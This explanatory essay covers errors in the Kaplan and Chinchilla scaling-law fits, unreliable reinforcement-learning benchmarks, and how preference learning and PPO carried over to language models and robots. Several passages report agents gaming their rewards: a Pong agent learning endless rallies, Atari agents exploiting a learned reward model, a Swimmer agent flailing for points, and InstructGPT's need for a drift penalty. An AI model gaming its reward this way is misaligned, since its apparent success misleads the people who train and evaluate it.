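They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which overstates the loss from limited data by about 13 percent for a typical run. More importantly, their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to meet its stopping condition.

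The early stop also made the result look too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range only 0.001 wide for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500. Their own range was about 50 times wider. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, their fit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

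A 2024 blog post, also called *Chinchilla Scaling*, reported errors in how data was extracted from the chart for the paper of the same name. The paper's explanation does not depend only on the extracted data, however, because Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the program had stopped early.

Hoffmann and colleagues' second method fits a parabola to the losses at each budget, but the real curve is only approximately a parabola. When α and β differ, one side of the curve is steeper than the other, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola misses the true minimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens even without noise, by applying the method to losses generated from the published Chinchilla formula. The constant in the fitted law was off by 4.1 percent when the models ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size, and by 0.3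 percent when they ranged from half to twice the best size.

In this ideal case, the error is the same at every budget, so the exponent is still correct. In real experiments, researchers do not know the best size in advance, and if the range of sizes they test is off-centre by a different amount at each budget, the exponent will be wrong too.

Meta used this parabola method for its Llama 3 models, and Czech and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from Meta's published chart. At the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the optimum from the parabolas used about 60 percent more text than the optimum from fitting the whole formula, and therefore had less than two-thirds of the parameters. Czech and colleagues estimated that this difference would waste 6.5 percent of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. When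 they removed off-centre data and budgets where the curve was too flat, the two methods almost agreed.

That penalty is small for such a large error in model size because loss changes slowly near the best split. Developers who followed the 2020 law ended up much further from the best split. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula, a model with the best split could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

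### How much error the Chinchilla result can absorb

Even the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper are uncertain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of the 50 models listed in the Chinchilla paper from their published width, depth and other dimensions. None matched the reported size, and the largest discrepancy was 15.2 percent. When the team repeated the fit with the recalculated sizes, the best ratio was still about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio varied slightly less with the compute budget, but the difference was within the margin of error.

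They then distorted the model sizes to see what would change the result. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the best ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Random errors mostly made the estimates less certain. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters did change the trend, because 40 million parameters is nearly all of the smallest model but a tiny part of the largest. The fitted α rose from 0.199 with 40 million subtracted to 0.481 with 40 million added. If β stays near 0.37, the exponent for the best size falls from about 0.65 to 0.43.

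Leaving out the embeddings is an error of this type, so the experiment supports both explanations of the 2020 law. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla. Their tests support this for mistakes in counting parameters, but the tests changed only the model sizes, not the losses. A bad warm-up or a poor learning rate changes the losses, and the tests did not measure how much the losses could change before the result did.

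### Was this Goodhart's law?

The error in the first scaling law is a poor example of Goodhart's law. Nobody was rewarded for a high exponent, and Chinchilla's benchmark results show that loss remained a useful measure when researchers tried to lower it.

Kaplan and colleagues would have come closer to the right answer if they had tried harder to lower the loss of their small models. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets. These changes also removed most of the error in the exponent that remained after they had counted the last layer. This is the opposite of what Goodhart's law predicts, since more pressure on a measure should make it less reliable.

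The error most closely matches the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because developers used the 2020 scaling law far outside the range where anyone had checked it. But an incomplete count of compute and settings that suited only the larger models had already distorted the relation within that range. Small models were disadvantaged in the same way as badly tuned baselines in papers on new optimisers, although here nobody benefited.

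There is a better case that Goodhart's law applied to the number of parameters. Larger models had generally been better, so developers may have made size a goal in itself and built models whose size no longer reflected their quality. MT-NLG, which was trained on half a token of text per parameter, could be an example. However, developers who believed the 2020 law would also have built very large models, so their choices are weak evidence that they pursued size for its own sake.

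The first scaling law was wrong mainly because Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments, and reusing settings made the error worse. They used the same warm-up and basic batch size for models that differed in size by a factor of a million, and later developers seem to have copied GPT-3's amount of training text.

### Two years to correct, four to explain

The correction came two years after Kaplan and colleagues' paper, and the explanation of the error came two years after that. Some of this delay was due to researchers not publishing enough detail and data. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, tried to fit the formula from the 2020 paper and repeatedly got the absurd result that the best amount of training data was a single token. They suspect this is partly because the 2020 paper omits many details of training and fitting.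 Hoffmann and colleagues did not release their losses either, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to read them from the colours of a chart.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own explanation also went largely untested. They showed that a badly matched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between model size and training data. Li and colleagues still list learning-rate decay among the main causes Porian and colleagues identified, although Porian and colleagues' experiments found that it was not one.

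A shortage of computing power does not explain the second delay well. All of Porian and colleagues' experiments together took about 3 × 10^21 operations, or half a percent of what it took to train Chinchilla, and Pearce and Song's main argument required no training. A chart in the 2020 paper even contained a clue to the warm-up problem, since the best number of steps at many budgets was close to or below the 3,000 steps of warm-up. Once Chinchilla had given developers a better rule, they probably had little practical reason to find out why the old one had failed.

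There is also good evidence that the field corrected itself. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their equations would contradict each other at large budgets. One commenter on the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* recalls a lot of discussion at the time about how differently the two laws extrapolated, but doubts whether there was enough. DeepMind had followed the old pattern when it built Gopher, then published the evidence that the model was too big. When Besiroglu and colleagues questioned the Chinchilla fit, Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the mistake within weeks.

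The two-year delay before Chinchilla is therefore hard to blame on research culture, because few organisations could have afforded the experiments that Hoffmann and colleagues needed. Research culture is easier to blame for the next two years, when inexpensive experiments could have found the cause of the error but the missing details made them harder to design. Even so, the delay in explaining the error wasted little of developers' compute, because they could already follow the newer law.

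### A checklist for scaling studies

Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 45 fitted a numerical law. Only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 provided the code for their analysis, and 17 provided scores or trained models. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points had used fewer than 50.

Li and colleagues therefore wrote a checklist of what such a paper should report. It has four parts, and each covers details that were wrong or missing in the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies:

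| Part | What to report | Related problem |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the law | Equation, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them | Kaplan's law for loss and compute had no minimum loss |
| Training | Number and sizes of models, data, hyperparameters, how to count parameters and compute | Missing last layer, long warm-up, one batch size |
| Data collection | Trained models, number of measurements per law, test data and metric | Chinchilla's losses available only as colours in a chart |
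| Fitting | Objective, algorithm, its settings and starting values, data used, validation | Fitting program that stopped early |

Reporting a choice does not make it correct. Kaplan and colleagues reported that they had left out the embeddings, but it took four years for anyone to show how this had affected the exponent. Pearce and Song go further than the checklist and recommend counting all parameters and all compute.

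Li and colleagues also refitted existing data in many ways and found that ordinary choices could change the result. The best ratio at large compute budgets came out below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with ratios of at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with ratios of at least 22. Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of the best one for each, also changed the results greatly. They say no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

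This makes validation, the last item on the checklist, especially important, but most of the papers did not report any meaningful test of their law. The usual test is to train a larger model and check whether its loss matches the prediction. Porian and colleagues did this with a 901-million-parameter model, and the loss matched. But a single model can only confirm the predicted loss. Testing the predicted model size requires training at least two models of different sizes with the same large compute budget, as DeepMind did with Gopher and Chinchilla.

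## What scores on Atari and simulated-robot tasks measure

The scaling laws extrapolated from small language models to large ones. Reinforcement learning researchers often try to extrapolate further, from video games and simulated robots to real machines and people.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it chooses an action based on what it observes, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent learns by changing its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. In a video game, the observation is the screen, the actions are joystick movements, and the reward is usually the change in points. The agent's actions determine what data it gets, so a chance event early in training can affect everything it learns later.

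### Atari games and simulated bodies

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced a testbed (ALE) that connects learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 games console with 128 bytes of working memory. They built it to evaluate "general, domain-independent AI technology". They wanted tasks that were varied, resembled problems people might face in practice, and came from someone with no stake in the results. Commercial games met the last condition because their designers were trying to entertain people.

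They also proposed a safeguard against fitting a method to the test. Researchers would tune a method on five games, then run it, ideally only once, on 50 others picked at random. One of the team's own methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest. Many researchers have since dropped the safeguard and now tune and test on the same games.

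Points mean different things in different games, so researchers usually rescale them:

normalised score = (agent's score − random play) / (human tester's score − random play)

Atari scores can be scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. Averages of these scores can mislead. Two algorithms have scored above 50 on *James Bond*, so that game alone adds about 0.9 to their average over 55 games. Researchers therefore often report the median score across games, but the median would stay the same even if an agent scored zero on almost half of them.

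MuJoCo, the other standard testbed, is a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Its tasks include HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg. The agent normally receives the position and speed of each joint and is rewarded mainly for moving forward.

### Settings outside the algorithm

Researchers describe a reinforcement learning algorithm in mathematical terms, but they have to make many further choices to connect it to a game. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, lists these choices for the ALE:

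| Setting | Usual choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | 4 | Each action repeats for four frames, so the agent acts 15 times a second |
| Frame stack | 4 | The agent sees its last four observations together |
| Action set | Reduced | In *Phoenix*, the agent chooses among 8 actions instead of 18 |
| Losing a life | Depends on the library | May or may not end the episode |
| Reward clipping | −1 to 1 | Gaining 1 point and gaining 1,000 points look the same |
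| Sticky actions | 25 percent | The emulator sometimes repeats the previous action |

Castro varied the first four settings while training DQN, the 2015 algorithm that made the ALE famous by playing some of its games better than people. He ran each version five times and found that any of the four settings could change performance considerably. Frame stacking probably matters because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving.

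Software libraries differ in when they end an Atari episode, which is easy to overlook. By default, Gymnasium and Dopamine end it when the game is over, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it when the player loses a life. An agent trained with episodes that end at a lost life learns that no reward follows, so it has a stronger reason to stay alive. Two researchers could therefore run the same algorithm with default settings and get different results.

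Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can get a high score by memorising a sequence of moves. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) introduced sticky actions, which repeat an agent's actions at random, to prevent this. They also found that researchers were using the environment in many different ways, which made published scores hard to compare.

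The score researchers report differs from the quantity agents learn to maximise. Most agents discount future rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for every step of delay. A reward 100 decisions away is then worth about 37 percent of an immediate one, though with a frame skip of 4 it is less than seven seconds away. The published score counts all points equally. Castro suggests that this difference may be useful as a kind of test, but wants researchers to state the discount factors for both training and evaluation.

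Training length varies even more. DQN's developers used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. A later version of the benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions, or just under two hours of play. Other studies have used 4, 40 or 100 million frames, often to save computing time. Ceron and colleagues found in 2024 that training length can change which algorithm ranks first.

Researchers also save time by running only some of the games. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements, on different subsets of games. The ranking could change dramatically from one subset to another, as the benchmark lottery would predict. Aitchison and colleagues proposed sets of five and ten games, chosen because they predict results on the full suite. These sets make it harder to choose games that favour a new method, but they still give only an average.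 Castro would rather have researchers study each game separately and ask why a method helps on some but not others.

### How tuned Rainbow overtook SimPLe

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe, an algorithm that learns to predict what will happen next in a game, then practises on those predictions so that it needs less real play. After 100,000 interactions with each game, it appeared to do better than the Rainbow algorithm.

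The team had tuned Rainbow for this comparison, but only by trying 12 combinations of three settings on a single game, *Pong*. They trained each combination for a million interactions, while the main test allowed only 100,000. With the best combination, Rainbow began learning only after 20,000 interactions. That delay was 2 percent of a tuning run but 20 percent of the main test, so the search probably favoured settings that were bad for short training.

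van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt SimPLe's advantage. Rainbow stores its past experience and learns from it repeatedly. For situations the agent has already met, this record is as good as a perfect model of the game, so practising from the same situations with an imperfect model should not work better. They found that in a like-for-like comparison Rainbow scored higher than SimPLe, with less experience and less computation.

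*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that another retuned version of Rainbow, called OTRainbow, beat SimPLe on exactly half of the games and lost on the other half. SimPLe took more than three weeks to train and used orders of magnitude more computation. The two results differ on whether Rainbow is better, but neither supports the original claim that learning a model of the game had made the agent more data-efficient.

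### Random seeds and different code

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a large gap can occur, but not how often. At the time, researchers commonly averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few.

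The team also compared three public implementations of TRPO, using the same network and hyperparameters:

| Implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

OpenAI's version of TRPO was the best on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah. A researcher who used it as the baseline on HalfCheetah could have claimed a large improvement over TRPO with a method that scored lower than the original code. Using a larger network also reduced the Hopper score of PPO, another popular algorithm, from 2,790 to 61. The paper attributes some of this sensitivity to hyperparameters that need to change along with the network.

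### How many runs a comparison needs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the uncertainty in published comparisons. They trained five algorithms from the Atari 100k benchmark 100 times each on all 26 games, whereas earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. They then drew small sets from these 100 runs to see what another laboratory might have reported.

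They found that the median score needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. When they artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25 percent, they needed about 25 runs to detect the improvement, and they needed about 100 to detect a 10 percent rise. Small samples also biased the median. For the SPR algorithm, the median from 5 runs differed from the median from 100 by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a rival. Van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow may be better than OTRainbow, although the published medians suggested the opposite.

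Some of the reported gains came from a different way of scoring. Most researchers report an agent's performance at the end of training, but the developers of an algorithm called CURL took the maximum over several evaluations, which inflates the result. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the retuned Rainbow the same way, it scored far higher than CURL, which its developers had claimed was better.

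Other benchmarks had similar problems. On six simulated-robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the team estimated how likely each new algorithm was to beat its predecessor on a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, the probability was only 50 to 70 percent, and for one it was 40 to 50 percent. These probabilities don't measure the size of the improvement, so an algorithm with a probability near 50 percent could still be much better on a few games.

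Running everything 100 times is rarely an option. On the full-length benchmark, five runs on more than 50 games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so 100 runs would take more than 50 years. The team therefore proposed a way to get more information from a few runs:

1. Pool the normalised scores from all the runs on all the games, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. This is the interquartile mean.
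2. For each game, draw a new set of runs at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and calculate the interquartile mean again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The interquartile mean is less affected than the mean by an extreme score on one game, and it varies less from sample to sample than the median does. The resulting ranges were accurate with as few as ten runs but too narrow with three.

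### High scores without the intended skill

More runs make a score more reliable but don't show what skill it reflects. In MuJoCo's Swimmer task, a chain of segments is supposed to swim through a fluid. Henderson and colleagues noticed that an agent could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The rising reward looked like successful learning on a graph, and only a video showed that the agent was not swimming properly.

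Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on four MuJoCo tasks using camera images instead of joint positions. When they replaced the images with random noise, two common algorithms learned policies that scored just as well. These policies must have chosen actions without using visual input, which is called open-loop control. The researchers suspect that even the agents given real images had settled on a mediocre policy that ignored the images. The experiment shows that an agent could match these scores without seeing anything, but not that it could master the tasks that way.

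Atari agents used the images on the screen, but their high scores depended partly on how easy it was to pick out objects against a plain background. Researchers replaced the black backgrounds of 16 games with videos of driving cars and trained agents on the new versions. The rules and objects stayed the same, but performance fell only slightly on some games, while on others the agents failed completely.

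### Solving a simulator and preparing for deployment

Whether a score is good also depends on why the researcher is using the simulator. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) describe two purposes in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*. Some researchers want to solve the simulator itself, for example to find the best controller for a planned water treatment plant. Others use it as a proxy for deployment, where an agent must learn in a single environment outside the researcher's control and its mistakes have real consequences.

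| | Simulator as a proxy for deployment | Solving the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | One | As many as the computer can run |
| Resetting to a chosen state | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Trying several outcomes from one state | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Main measure | Reward earned while learning | Best policy found, and computation used |

The ALE's first results show how much access to the simulator can affect scores. The emulator can save a game's state and return to it later. Bellemare and colleagues used this feature to test a search program that tried possible moves in the emulator before making each real one, taking about 15 seconds per decision. On *Asterix*, it scored 290,700 points, while the best learning agent scored 987 and a human beginner scored 620. The learning agents played without this feature, as they would have to in deployment.

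Resets can also help an agent learn. The Go-Explore algorithm did very well on difficult Atari games by returning to promising states and exploring from there, which some researchers called cheating. Vandergrift and colleagues think this is a perfectly good way to solve a simulator, and that researchers objected because Go-Explore's developers had not made clear that solving the simulator was their goal. Vandergrift and colleagues also used resets for the first half of an agent's training on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The agent ended with a better policy than one trained without resets. However, they had chosen starting states close to the goal, so the agent also benefited from their knowledge of the task.

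Parallel copies are much more common than resets, because modern software makes them available with a single line of code. PQN, an algorithm known for its speed, can learn from up to 1,024 copies of a simulator at once. Vandergrift and colleagues ran it on a miniature version of *Asterix*, first with 128 copies and then with one, and repeated each experiment 30 times. With one copy and otherwise default settings, PQN was much slower and performed worse, because it updates its network after a fixed number of steps in each copy. Each update therefore used 32 observations instead of 4,096.

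The team restored the original amount of data per update by running the single copy for 4,096 steps between updates. This fixed the performance loss, but the copy had to run 128 times as many steps for each update. In a factory where the agent acts every five minutes, 4,096 steps would take two weeks. Spreading them across 128 identical factories would cut that to less than three hours, but nobody has that many to experiment on. The experiment covered only one small game, and other games might show a smaller loss at default settings. Still, any algorithm that relies on parallel copies has to collect the missing data some other way when only one is available.

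The choice of measure can also change whether an agent looks successful. Suppose an agent earns 100 points per episode for the first half of training and 20 for the second half. Its best policy scores 100, and a researcher who only wants to solve the simulator can save that policy and ignore the later decline. If the same training took place in deployment, the agent would average only 60 points and would be getting worse. Vandergrift and colleagues observed a similar collapse when they trained PPO for 50 million steps.

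Most papers measure performance by pausing the learning, switching off random exploration and testing the current policy in a fresh copy of the environment. The resulting scores leave out any losses caused by exploration. The difference was modest in the two examples tested, but it would be much larger where one exploratory action could ruin an episode or damage equipment.

Hyperparameter tuning also hides how much experience a result required. If a researcher tries 50 settings for a million steps each and then reports a fresh run with the best one, the published graph shows a million steps, although finding that result took 51 million. The failed attempts use only computing time in a simulator, but at a water treatment plant they would be 50 periods of bad dosing. Giving two algorithms equal tuning budgets doesn't solve this problem, because neither could make that many harmless attempts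 in deployment.

### The case for solving simulators and for old testbeds

Solving a simulator can be worthwhile in itself. A program that finds a faster way to multiply matrices or a better move in Go is useful, and it doesn't have to learn in a physical environment. Vandergrift and colleagues agree, and think researchers with this goal should exploit the simulator more, by resetting it as well as running parallel copies. They want each paper to state its purpose and use methods and measures that fit that purpose.

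It is often unclear whether researchers want to solve a game or to use it as preparation for deployment. Dreamer, an algorithm that achieved record results in *Minecraft*, learns its own model of the game for planning. That would make sense as preparation for deployment, because a researcher who only wanted to solve *Minecraft* could plan with the game itself. But Dreamer trained on 64 copies of the game at once, which would be impossible for an agent learning in a single real environment.

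Another reply is that researchers should use whatever gives the quickest results and deal with deployment later. Vandergrift and colleagues have no objection, provided that researchers disclose which parts of a method depend on the simulator, which someone adapting the method later would need to know.

Castro defends the ALE for a different reason: researchers can still use the games to study how an algorithm responds to its settings, when it fails and which kinds of game it suits. Many researchers consider the benchmark saturated, because agents can now outperform the human tester even with under two hours of play and further gains are hard to get. Castro replies that few of them ever wanted to build better Atari players. The games are useful for studying algorithms because researchers know them well, they vary widely, and independent designers made them. Others have extended the suite with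 continuous controls, hidden parts of the screen and several players, so researchers can test one change at a time in games they already know.

Castro's experiments are good examples of such work, since they would have been just as informative if DQN's scores had been far from the record. There is less evidence that what researchers learn this way carries over to other problems. His results on frame stacking and lost lives concern Atari, and he acknowledges that most, if not all, successful uses of reinforcement learning outside research have needed a team of experts. Researchers could test his argument by using lessons from Atari to predict, before any tuning, which algorithm and settings will work best on a new problem.

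## From reinforcement learning testbeds to applied work

One of the main methods for training chatbots comes from experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. This method is useful for studying what transfers from a testbed, because the idea, the algorithm and the settings can each transfer without the others. Physical machines are a harder case because practice on them is slow and mistakes are expensive.

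### Preference learning, from Pong to GPT-3

It is hard to write a reward function for scrambling an egg, but easy to see which of two attempts went better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, based a training method on such comparisons. A person watches two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the predicted rewards. The basic formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is:

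P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If they are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if R₁ is larger by 1, it is 73 percent.

On eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents made progress on most of them, but on *Qbert* the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, which is weak evidence because random seeds matter so much on such tasks. The team gave a more convincing demonstration by teaching the one-legged Hopper to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

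When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent optimised that part, as Goodhart's law would predict. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added human demonstrations on nine games and also found agents exploiting the reward model.

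OpenAI then applied the method to text, first to summaries and later to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how it turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

1. People wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People compared the model's answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.
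3. The model trained by reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model against the reward model. The second step was essentially the 2017 method with whole answers in place of video clips. OpenAI collected most of the comparisons before the third step, so it needed another way to stop the model from exploiting the reward model. It added a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step.

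### Clipping and the value network in PPO

Christiano and colleagues used the algorithms A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots. InstructGPT used PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a month after the preference paper. All three algorithms make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

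To know what to expect, PPO trains a value network, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current state. In the simplest case, the advantage of an action is:

A = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

V is the value network's prediction and γ is the discount factor. If the network predicts 10 points, the agent gains 3, and the network then predicts 9 more, then with γ = 0.99 the advantage is 3 + 8.91 − 10, or about 1.9. Without these predictions, a good move in a hopeless position would look bad because the game still ended badly. PPO usually combines such estimates over many steps.

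Clipping deals with a different problem. PPO saves data by reusing each batch for several updates, but repeated updates on the same batch can change the policy too much. For each action, let p be its new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of:

min(p × A, clip(p, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any p outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 10 percent. The objective stops rising once the probability reaches 12 percent, so raising it further with this batch gains nothing. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the probability falls to 8 percent. Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping does not apply when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if the probability of a good action has fallen to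 5 percent, PPO still pushes it back up.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven MuJoCo tasks, with three random seeds each. On a scale where random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the version with no limit on the size of updates averaged −0.39. That average was negative because of HalfCheetah, where the unlimited version did far worse than random. The best version that penalised large updates averaged 0.74. On these tasks, limiting the size of updates therefore mattered much more than how it was limited.

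On Atari, the result depended on the measure. PPO won 30 of 49 games by average score over all of training, but only 19 by score at the end of training. ACER, a more complicated algorithm, won 28 by that second measure. The team also changed PPO's settings between the two testbeds. On MuJoCo, PPO collected 2,048 steps before each round of updates and went through them ten times. On Atari, it collected 128 steps from each of eight copies of the game, went through them three times, and shrank the clipping range from 0.1 to zero during training.

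### How much of PPO language models needed

Training a language model with PPO usually requires four large networks: the model itself, a frozen copy for measuring how far the model has drifted, the reward model and the value network. Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) asked in *Back to Basics* whether this complexity was justified. PPO's safeguards were designed for agents that start with random behaviour, when updates are noisy and a bad one can ruin the policy. A language model already writes fluently before this training and assigns most of the probability to a few sensible next words.

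In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time, and training went no worse without it. The value network was also less useful than in a game. It estimates how promising a half-finished answer is, but the reward model scores only finished answers, and nothing unpredictable happens between one word and the next. The researchers therefore treated each answer as a single action. They sampled several answers to the same prompt and subtracted from each reward the average of the others. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last answer has an advantage of 6 − 2, or 4. This simpler method, a version of a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE, beat PPO on summaries and dialogue with models of about 7 billion parameters.

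The Chinese company DeepSeek had published a similar simplification, GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, earlier that month, and later used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value network with a group of answers to the same prompt:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

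This works well for text because a developer can return to the same prompt as often as needed, much like resetting a simulator. A value network is harder to replace in robotics because a robot cannot return to exactly the same position eight times. Researchers have kept simplifying PPO for language models. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing the clipping that GRPO kept.

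The idea of learning a reward from comparisons therefore transferred almost unchanged, but only part of the algorithm did. Training still works mainly by making better-than-expected answers more likely, but the value network proved optional and clipping may be too. The evidence for transfer is weakest for the settings, which Schulman and colleagues had already changed between robots and Atari. PPO's benchmark scores would also have been a poor guide to which parts to keep, since the limit on updates that prevented failure on HalfCheetah made little difference to Ahmadian and colleagues' language models.

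### Robots, fusion and data-centre cooling

PPO also became a standard algorithm for robots that learn in simulation. In 2022, Rudin and colleagues used it to train a four-legged robot to walk by running thousands of simulated copies at once on a single graphics processor. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough terrain, and the policy then worked on a real robot. They used almost the same algorithm as the testbeds had, but added rewards for moving smoothly, terrain that became harder as the robots improved, and simulated noise and shoves to prepare the policy for real conditions.

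Teaching a robotic hand to turn objects took more work. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's project to do this with a hand that had 24 degrees of freedom. The physical set-up included 16 tracking cameras and three video cameras. The team of 16 people also had to design the rewards, the timing and the simulator.

DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center built a controller for a tokamak, a device that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma in fusion experiments. They trained the controller in a simulator and then ran it on a real tokamak, where it read magnetic measurements and set voltages for the coils that shape the plasma. DeepMind had developed the learning algorithm on more general control problems, but the project also depended on an accurate plasma simulator and on physicists who knew where the simulator was unreliable and could write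 rewards that kept the controller away from those conditions.

In 2018, a Google team (Lazic and colleagues) took a simpler approach to data-centre cooling. Their controller explored cautiously for a few hours on a real server floor, fitted a linear model of how fans and valves affected temperature, and used the model to plan. It ran more efficiently than the existing controllers. This was reinforcement learning in the broad sense, but it drew little on the large networks that had done well on Atari. Engineers chose the measurements, the safe ranges and the model's simple form.

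Published accounts rarely include the number of hours of expert work that went into such projects, so we can compare the projects only roughly. Castro lists ten deployments, including gas turbines, inventory management and high-altitude balloons, although the balloon project has ended. One of them, Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, needed "extensive engineering work, practical RL expertise, realistic simulators, and parameter tuning", according to the team that built it.

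A list of deployments also leaves out the projects that were never deployed. Zhou and colleagues describe a controller for heating, lighting, blinds and windows that chose among 2,371,842 combinations of actions. Its developers tested it on ten years of weather data from two cities, but never in a building. Most of the research that Zhou and colleagues review on sensors and automated equipment also stopped at simulation.

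### Choosing an algorithm by training time

Engineers who train robots in simulation often choose PPO even though it learns less from each interaction than competing algorithms. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that this choice can be sensible. The team compared PPO with SAC and TD-MPC2, two algorithms known for learning from little data, on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions to reach strong performance. When the team compared hours instead of interactions, PPO was often ahead because it collected data from 2,048 simulations at once.

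SAC and TD-MPC2 each ran in a single simulation, the default for both, so the result is a fair comparison of common set-ups but not of the algorithms at their best. Other researchers have begun to run SAC in parallel, which could change the ranking again. PPO would also lose its advantage if the agent had to learn on one real machine.

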